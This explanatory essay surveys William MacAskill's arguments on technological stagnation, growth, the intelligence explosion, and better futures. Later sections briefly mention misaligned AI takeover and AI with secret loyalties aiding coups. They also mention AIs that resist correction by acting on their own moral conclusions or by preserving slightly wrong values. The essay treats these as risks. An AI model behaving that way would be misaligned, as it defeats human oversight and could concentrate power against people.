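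Earlier stagnations were local. When science slowed in the Islamic world after its golden age, people elsewhere carried on. MacAskill sees several reasons why a global stagnation might last a long time, even though only one society would have to start making progress again to end it. A single world culture could turn against science, catastrophes could keep interrupting the recovery, and a shrunken population would need to grow for many generations before it saw any economic benefit. Religious groups with large families might repopulate the world, but modern secular culture has already drawn some such groups towards smaller families.

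MacAskill argues that even if there is a 90% chance that a stagnation lasts only a couple of centuries, a 10% chance that it lasts 10,000 years makes the expected length more than a thousand years. Most of that average comes from the 10% case. For a stagnation to last 10,000 years, every society on Earth would have to fail to restart progress for about twice as long as writing has existed.

New technology could also end a stagnation. Human cloning could produce more people with exceptional scientific talent, and one of the scientists who first cloned macaques said in 2018 that there was no technical barrier to cloning humans. AGI would be far more powerful because it could do the research itself, but MacAskill did not feel he could count on it when he wrote the book. He cites forecasts that put the chance of AGI or something close to it by 2100 at between about 20% and as much as 90%.

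### How risk builds up

Suppose a stalled civilisation has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year. Its chance of getting through *n* years without one is 0.999ⁿ, so its chance of catastrophe is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

| Yearly risk | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years | Over 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
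| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

MacAskill puts the risk of a catastrophe with billions of deaths at 10%, which implies a yearly risk of about 0.1%. But humanity could recover from most such catastrophes. Leaving aside a takeover by misaligned AI, he puts the risk that civilisation ends this century at between 0.1% and 1%, which corresponds roughly to the lower two rows. At that rate, a thousand years of stagnation would carry a risk of between 1% and 10%. His colleague Toby Ord is more worried, and puts the risk from engineered pandemics alone at one in thirty per century. If it stayed at that level, it would add up to 29% over a thousand years.

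Using MacAskill's average length of over a thousand years also exaggerates the danger, because a civilisation can end only once. On the 0.01% row, two centuries carry a 2% risk and 10,000 years carry 63%. Weighted by his own split between short and long stagnations, the risk is about 8%. Multiplying by his 35% chance that a stagnation happens at all gives just under 3%, about the same as his estimate for a misaligned AI takeover. On the bottom row the result is about 0.4%. The higher figure is enough to justify a chapter, but it depends on every slowdown he counts in the 35% turning into centuries of standstill.

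So far this section has held the yearly risk constant, but the case against stagnation depends on how that risk would change if progress continued. Suppose it starts at 0.1% and better defences halve it every 50 years. A growing civilisation then has only a 7% chance of ever suffering the catastrophe. If progress first stalls for a thousand years, with the yearly risk stuck at 0.1%, the chance rises to 66%. MacAskill stresses that the risk from a stagnation adds to the other risks, because once progress resumes, people still have to survive all the dangerous inventions that lay ahead before it stalled.

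Suppose instead that new weapons double the risk every 50 years. The chance of catastrophe over 150 years is then 40% with growth and 14% without it. Stagnation is safer while it lasts, but the risk rises in the same way once growth resumes. The delay has a lasting benefit only if people use it to get better at handling the dangers that follow.

Some people would welcome slower growth. In 2022 MacAskill told Wiblin that he could see only one argument against clean energy, which was that technology is outrunning society's wisdom and slower growth over the coming centuries would give moral reasoning and politics time to catch up. He said "I think that's not true" but didn't explain why. The stagnation chapter suggests a reason, that societies may become less wise when growth stops. But he also wants a long reflection before humanity does anything irreversible, which assumes that people can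 make moral progress given enough time. The two views are compatible if humanity gets through its most dangerous period first and then slows down to think. Together, though, they leave him without a general reason to reject slower growth. His remark also doesn't settle whether to slow an intelligence explosion, the very rapid rise in AI capability that could follow once AI does AI research.

### Does growth make civilisation safer?

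Aschenbrenner argued in *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, that growth is safer than stagnation. He thinks humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet willing to spend enough on safety. A society that stagnated now would stay at this high level of risk.

He developed the idea formally in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a paper he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, a society that grows twice as fast spends half as long at each level, so it builds up half as much risk on the way. Under the same assumption, a society that stops at a level with any risk will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

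People in the model then choose between consumption and safety. As they get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. In the cases Aschenbrenner considers most plausible, risk rises at first and later falls, much as pollution often does as countries get richer. Faster growth makes the near future more dangerous but improves the odds of surviving in the long run.

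This is the best formal support for MacAskill's chapter, but its hopeful result depends on safety spending being effective enough. If new technology adds danger faster than any affordable spending can remove it, risk never falls. The result also assumes that society as a whole chooses sensibly, but rival governments racing to build a weapon do not weigh everyone's survival against everyone's consumption. And some dangers, which might include building the first AGI, come from the step to a new technology rather than from the years spent living with it. Arriving sooner does not reduce these dangers, and could increase them by leaving less time to prepare.

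Growth also brings many technologies at once. In *Book Review*, Alexander agrees that longtermists might want to prevent stagnation if this speeds up defences against nuclear weapons and not better nuclear weapons, but he says nobody can ever be sure that it will. His objection applies to promoting growth in general, but much less to funding vaccines or early detection of new viruses.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review, calls "stagnation" a misleading label for any society whose economy isn't growing. This complaint has less force against MacAskill's argument, which depends on technology continuing to improve in ways that protect people. An economy could in principle stop growing and still produce better vaccines, and the calculation above would give no reason to worry about such an economy.

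### Schliesser on models and forecasts

Schliesser thinks MacAskill treats growth models as a guide to the distant future, though the people who built them do not. He quotes Jones, who wrote that his results "are not a forecast" and listed ways they could fail: AI might produce enough ideas to keep growth going, medicine might reduce mortality to zero, or groups with large families might come to dominate. Schliesser adds that small errors in a model grow over long periods, and that the next leap in productivity need not have the same causes as the last one.

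He goes too far when he says that MacAskill's argument depends on stagnation being inevitable, since MacAskill puts the probability at 35%. The point about errors can be checked. If each doubling of technology took eight times as much research as the one before, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, the ceiling in the earlier example would be 2.4 times today's level instead of three times. If it took only twice as much, the ceiling would be five times today's level. The height of the ceiling depends on the model, but there is a ceiling in every case as long as the research workforce keeps shrinking. The weak point is the assumption that only people do research.

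Schliesser also asks why neither MacAskill nor Jones considers educating much of the world to Swiss standards. This is a good question, since ideas found anywhere can benefit everyone. The gain would happen only once, however. With research needs growing at 4% a year, doubling the world's researchers would keep growth steady for about 18 years. That could still be very valuable if something else is about to take over the research.

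### AI as the way out

GovAI's *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run* explains that AI can affect growth by helping to produce either ordinary goods and services or ideas. The second matters more for stagnation, because once AI systems do research, the amount of research depends on how many chips a society can build and run, and no longer on how many children people have.

This has begun to happen in mathematics, where AI systems have solved open problems that people had tried and failed to solve. Bloom and colleagues may still be right that ideas get harder to find, because the AI results came from an enormous increase in research effort and skill. But the model predicts stagnation only if effort can't keep up.

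Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, since it needs no laboratories and a computer can check a proof. A new drug needs trials, and a new kind of power plant has to be built before anyone knows how well it works. Solving famous problems in pure mathematics also does little for GDP or for defence against a pandemic. AI could therefore transform some fields long before the whole economy speeds up.

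Even if AGI takes a few decades to arrive, technology need not stagnate. In the notes to What We Owe The Future, MacAskill takes the forecasts to mean that AGI is plausible fairly soon, with perhaps a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. In the projection he used, world population peaks after 2050, so if AGI arrives by that year, it will end the shortage of researchers before the population starts to fall.

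MacAskill's 35% estimate for stagnation now looks much too high. In 2022, he gave stagnation half of the probability that remained after accounting for faster growth. If the chance of faster growth is now, say, 80%, and the other outcomes keep their proportions, the chance of stagnation falls to 10%. A long stagnation would require AI to run into limits that are not yet visible, a war or other disaster to destroy the means of building it, or governments to halt its development for centuries. If governments banned it permanently, most of the chapter's argument would apply again.

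In the book, MacAskill wrote that he did not know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad. One reason he gave in favour was that it could prevent stagnation. That reason is now much weaker, because AI research is already moving fast without help from longtermists.

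## From the 2022 book to AI and better futures

Some of the sharpest critics of *What We Owe the Future* were other longtermists. The magazine Asterisk headed Kelsey Piper's review, *What We Owe The Future*, with the remark that MacAskill's views were "eccentric" even within the movement he founded. One complaint was that the book understated the danger from AI. In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3%, while the forecasting group Samotsvety put it at 25%. Five of the group's members also put the chance of stagnation at 5%, compared with his 35%. Someone who read only the main text could easily miss that many longtermists give AI a much higher priority than causes such as clean energy.

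MacAskill welcomed the criticism. He said he had written for people who think it crazy that anyone could improve the far future, and that ranking the ways to do it would have taken several more books. He also agreed that most existential risk comes from AI, but said that many general readers dislike the subject. Their dislike explains why he did not put AI at the centre of the book, but not why his own estimate was about an eighth of the forecasters'.

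### A century of progress in a decade

His writing since then has centred on AI. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in under ten. That period would begin soon after AI systems, taken together, match the research output of all human scientists. They think AI is likely to reach that level within two decades and could do so much sooner.

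In their model, as in the one behind the stagnation chapter, each advance takes more research than the last. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, enough to improve technology by about 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times faster would take an immediate 21.5-fold jump in research effort (more than tenfold, because people working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work). To keep up that pace for a decade as ideas get harder to find, effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, multiplying it by another 29. By the end of the decade, research effort would be about 620 times today's level.

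MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI can supply far more than this. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. The number of equally able AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, it grows only fivefold a year after AI matches human researchers. Even at that rate, the amount of research would increase ten-million-fold within a decade, which their model converts into more than 300 years of progress.

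The argument is weakest on experiments, because more thinking can't make a drug trial finish sooner. They therefore raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which even the conservative scenario easily exceeds. They also try a harsher model, in a footnote that credits the economist Philip Trammell, where extra researchers soon have little to do but wait for results. In that model, ten million times as much research raises the growth of technology to about 20% a year, only a little above the 15% they need, and they accept that the case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find. They still consider a century in a decade "more likely than not". This judgement depends more on how far simulation and better-designed experiments can replace waiting than on how much AI labour grows.

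They worry that people and institutions won't speed up along with technology. If the twentieth century had run ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, can solve them. They are replying to the many people who expect superintelligence and think everything depends on aligning it, because humanity would lose control of a misaligned AI, while an aligned one could solve the remaining problems. A group of people could use AI to seize power before any AI could do so alone, because the group would already have some power. Some opportunities will also disappear. The United States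 and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, which would give them a reason to agree to share power before either wins the AI race. Whichever country wins will no longer have that reason.

### Surviving and Flourishing

In August 2025 MacAskill published a series of essays about what would be left to do if humanity avoided disaster. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the value of the long-term future as roughly the product of two factors:

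value of the future ≈ Surviving × Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement to the series, defines Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that nothing happens by 2100 to lock in a future worth almost nothing. Extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals would do that. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. The best feasible future is one that goes better than 99.99% of the possible outcomes.

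MacAskill describes 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing as close to his own views. On those figures, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, or 1.25 times as much, while raising Flourishing to 100% would raise it to 80%, or ten times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

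The next table gives the same comparison for other estimates. The first four rows use MacAskill's numbers, and the last assumes a good future is easy to get.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Value now | With perfect survival | With perfect flourishing | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 80% | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 32.5% | 50% | 65% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 4.75% | 5% | 95% | 361 |
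| 99% | 1% | 0.99% | 1% | 99% | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 90% | 80% | 0.4 |

Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever it is further from 100% than Surviving is. Some readers thought MacAskill was relying on a low estimate of existential risk. Posting online as wdmacaskill, he replied that if Flourishing is 10% or less, the argument holds as long as the risk this century is below 90%, although it gets much weaker as the risk rises.

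MacAskill had already given a low estimate of Flourishing in an endnote to the 2022 book, where he put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1% of the best we could feasibly achieve. He added that this was his biggest disagreement with Toby Ord, who gives humanity about an even chance of something close to the best future if it avoids catastrophe. But even if Flourishing were at 50% and Surviving at 80%, there would be four times as much to gain from improving Flourishing as from improving Surviving.

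The supplement also gives reasons to value survival less than people usually do. If a pandemic killed every human, another species might eventually build a civilisation on Earth, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. And a world that needs saving is probably in bad shape. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. The well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would otherwise achieve 19% of the value of the best future, while the badly run one has a 38% risk and would otherwise achieve 1%. Someone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in the badly run world, so the future they have saved has an expected value of only 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% they would have assumed. This is a good point, but the size of the reduction depends entirely on the invented numbers.

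A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* raised the more basic objection that future people may differ so much from us that we should expect the future to be neutral on balance, and added that the series doesn't discuss futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they thought them neither negligible nor very unlikely. If the objector is right, the case for work on survival weakens more than the case for improving the future, since preserving a future with an expected value of zero would bring no long-run gain. But if future people will be that different from us, it is harder to see how anyone today could improve their world.

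### Four steps from the model to a plan

The model shows how much room there is for improvement. To turn this into a reason to act, MacAskill also has to show that a near-best future is a narrow target, that people won't find it unaided, that choices made now can last, and that somebody can influence those choices.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, which he wrote with Moorhouse, defends the first step. They define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future, and suggest that a future's value may be the product of how well society does on many separate questions. If there were ten questions and society did 80% as well as possible on each, it would achieve only 11% of the best feasible value. A rich, free and peaceful society could also lose most of the possible value through one serious mistake, such as mistreating digital minds that far outnumber humans.

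Whether value works like this is a moral question. Someone who thinks a world without poverty, war or disease would be nearly as good as possible will put Flourishing close to 100%, and survival then matters more, as the last row of the table shows. MacAskill thinks even this common-sense utopia could fall far short of the best futures.

People could still reach a narrow target by aiming at it. Most people might come to hold the right moral views and act on them, or a minority might do so and trade with everybody else, who may care little about distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that either will happen by default. Few people may be motivated to do what is best, and trade works badly if one group has all the power or if people make threats. MacAskill says the argument doesn't need objective moral truth, because someone who rejects that idea can substitute the preferences they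 would have after ideal reflection. But people's ideal preferences may differ, so on that reading a future could be near-best for one person and mediocre for another.

For the third step, MacAskill relies on the lock-in mechanism from the 2022 book and the 2025 essay on path dependence.

MacAskill thinks the argument is most likely to fail at the fourth step, tractability. People will pay a great deal to reduce a threat to their lives once they understand it. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Hardly anyone cares as much about dividing other solar systems fairly, which makes that problem neglected but also makes it hard to get anyone to act on it. Much of the work also needs international regulation, whereas a single company or foundation can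 stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. New fields also take years to develop, and the supplement says that this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, which in August 2025 meant the second half of 2028 or later.

MacAskill is optimistic mainly because AI safety once looked just as hopeless. About a decade ago hardly any organisation worked on it, and he doubted that anyone could do much. There are now dozens of places to work or donate. This is good evidence that a new field can learn to use money and people, but weaker evidence of success, since nobody knows how much the growth of AI safety has reduced the risk of a takeover.

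By Forethought's rough estimates, Flourishing has about 100 times the scale of Surviving, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. The differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, so work on Flourishing should be about 100 times more valuable at the margin. Yet the supplement concludes only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". That caution seems right, but it means that MacAskill has limited confidence in his own multiplication. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, his announcement of the series, goes further, suggesting that flourishing should perhaps be "our main focus".

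### What MacAskill now recommends

In 2022, MacAskill's model of a person who changes history was the campaigner Benjamin Lay. MacAskill still thinks that good values are contingent and that the world could easily end up with bad ones. But moral campaigns are slow, and he now expects the decisive period to be short. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), most of his proposals concern who controls AI, what it values and which rules people adopt before it becomes very powerful. He warns that many of these proposals may be misguided or even harmful.

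MacAskill puts preventing autocracy after AGI first. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. AI could replace them, and it might be openly loyal to one leader or have a secret loyalty that nobody could detect. MacAskill suggests requiring AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and limiting even senior executives' access to the most powerful systems. He would also try to stop any single country, even a democracy, from dominating the world, because a democracy could become autocratic once its leaders no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

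He would also slow the intelligence explosion, so that people have more time for each decision. But a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. MacAskill thinks leaders in both Washington and Beijing would dislike an explosion fast enough to threaten their own positions, and that each would soon find out if the other sped up. They might therefore keep to agreed limits on new chips or power stations. Alternatively, a country with a large lead could slow down without any agreement. But a large lead also concentrates power, so this could lead to the autocracy he most wants to avoid. He prefers a coalition of democracies, a fully global project, or a leading country in which several companies share the power.

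His third proposal is to pay more attention to the character of AI. Safety researchers can try to give an AI good aims, make it accept correction, or prevent it from doing harm whatever its aims. MacAskill supports all three but thinks the first deserves more weight than it gets. If humans stay in control, they will rely on AI advice, and he wants AI advisers to have good character, just as he would rather a president be surrounded by such people than by yes-men. An AI that takes over might still leave humans a flourishing society on Earth if it cares about them even somewhat.

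Ideally, he says, such an AI would be unsure about ethics and motivated to find out what is good. An AI with slightly wrong values will probably try to preserve them, whereas one with a slightly wrong way of reasoning about values may correct itself. He doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they want their products to be predictable and uncontroversial. He also admits that an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may resist correction by people who disagree with them. For now, the staff who choose a model's values influence morality more directly than Lay ever did, and they need to persuade far fewer people.

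MacAskill wants to start discussing AI rights early, because he expects almost all future beings to be digital. Treating them as property could repeat the worst moral mistakes of the past, but giving them votes could put them in charge, since they could copy themselves and quickly outnumber humans. He says he has no good answer. He thinks granting AIs too many rights too soon would increase the risk of humans losing control, though paying them for their work might give them less reason to rebel.

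Space raises a similar problem on a larger scale. A country or company that captured much more of the sun's energy could outgrow all its rivals without fighting a war. Nearly all usable resources lie beyond the solar system, and MacAskill expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers". Because few people think about this now, he suggests adding a clause to new space laws that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system.

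He recommends temporary rules for decisions that nobody is yet wise enough to make. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent ones started five years later. The temporary terms made it easier to persuade countries other than the United States to join. Expiry dates are also a practical answer to part of the lock-in paradox, if whoever has power when a rule expires still allows a real choice.

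MacAskill thinks the most is at stake where people have a good chance of converging on the right views, and that there it is better to spread power and keep people with different moral outlooks talking to each other. He does not conclude that altruists should try to make their own values win. This position is more modest than the 2022 aim of promoting good values, and it partly answers the worry that longtermists want to steer the future themselves. But somebody still has to decide who counts as a "responsible actor" deserving of more influence.

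Most recently, in Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (October 2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable for donors to pay for AI labour during the intelligence explosion, and why wealthy donors should consider handing over much of their giving to others. MacAskill had already suggested in the 2025 essay that donors pay AI systems to work on strategic and philosophical questions as soon as the systems are good enough. If a few months of AI research can then replace years of human work, it makes sense to keep some money for that moment. But the research would be of little use if the people in power ignored it.

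### Viatopia

MacAskill describes the goal of these proposals in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). Viatopia is a halfway stage from which people could steer towards a near-best future without knowing in advance what it is. He compares it to education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what to do in life. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

He contrasts it with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias have usually looked dreadful to later generations. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks that won't be enough when many huge problems arrive together, because it doesn't settle, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down so we can become wiser first.

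He provisionally lists things that would help a society whatever its goals: material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to trade and avoid war, open options, reflective citizens, and debates that better arguments tend to win. Almost everyone would accept these, but they don't yet settle his question about the speed of AI, since faster AI could bring abundance sooner while raising the risk of catastrophe. His last item is that nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily. Hanson's objection to the long reflection, that whoever protects it could freeze values, applies here too.

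### Growth, stagnation and the 2022 probabilities

Material abundance is on the list because MacAskill now sees a more useful role for growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Moorhouse point out that richer societies tend to spend more on safety, fight fewer wars and become more democratic. If people enjoyed more of the wealth from AI before AI became dangerous, they would have more to lose and would probably be more cautious. Cowen made a similar point to him in 2022.

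In Forethought's list of proposals, MacAskill calls faster growth desirable but says that an economy that doubles every six months would be highly destabilising. Such an economy would be about a million times larger after ten years. In 2022 he rejected the idea that slower growth would give wisdom time to catch up, yet he now makes much the same case for slowing an intelligence explosion. The two positions are consistent if institutions can cope with growth of 2% or 3% a year but not with a century of change in a decade.

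His view of AI development has changed less than his reasons for it. In 2022 he was undecided, and the risk of stagnation was one reason to go faster. In the wdmacaskill comments he still describes himself as fairly agnostic, with a slight lean towards going faster at the moment. He thinks an earlier start would make the intelligence explosion more gradual, because a shortage of chips would hold it back. He also thinks it would alert society sooner. He wants the option of slowing down later, and says that how the explosion happens matters much more than when.

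Those comments were part of a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone and that the world must stop building it. MacAskill criticised the book, and one of its defenders thought he was playing down the danger. MacAskill accepted that his criticism may have sounded too calm, but said he expects humanity to get the future badly wrong "even if alignment is fine".

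In the same exchange, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%. His 2022 figure of 3% for a takeover falls within that range, so he seems to have changed his view much less on how likely disaster is than on how soon AI will transform the world. Elsewhere he has put total existential risk this century at a little below 20%. That figure isn't directly comparable with his 2022 figures for the end of civilisation, because it covers every way the future could turn out to be worth almost nothing.

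The 35% chance of stagnation is much harder to reconcile with what he now writes. He and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades and that, if it does, a century of progress in a decade will more likely than not follow. If "probably" means 75% and "more likely than not" means 60%, the chance of both is 45%, well above the 30% he gave in 2022 to faster growth of every kind. Including the chance of a milder AI-driven boom would raise the figure further.
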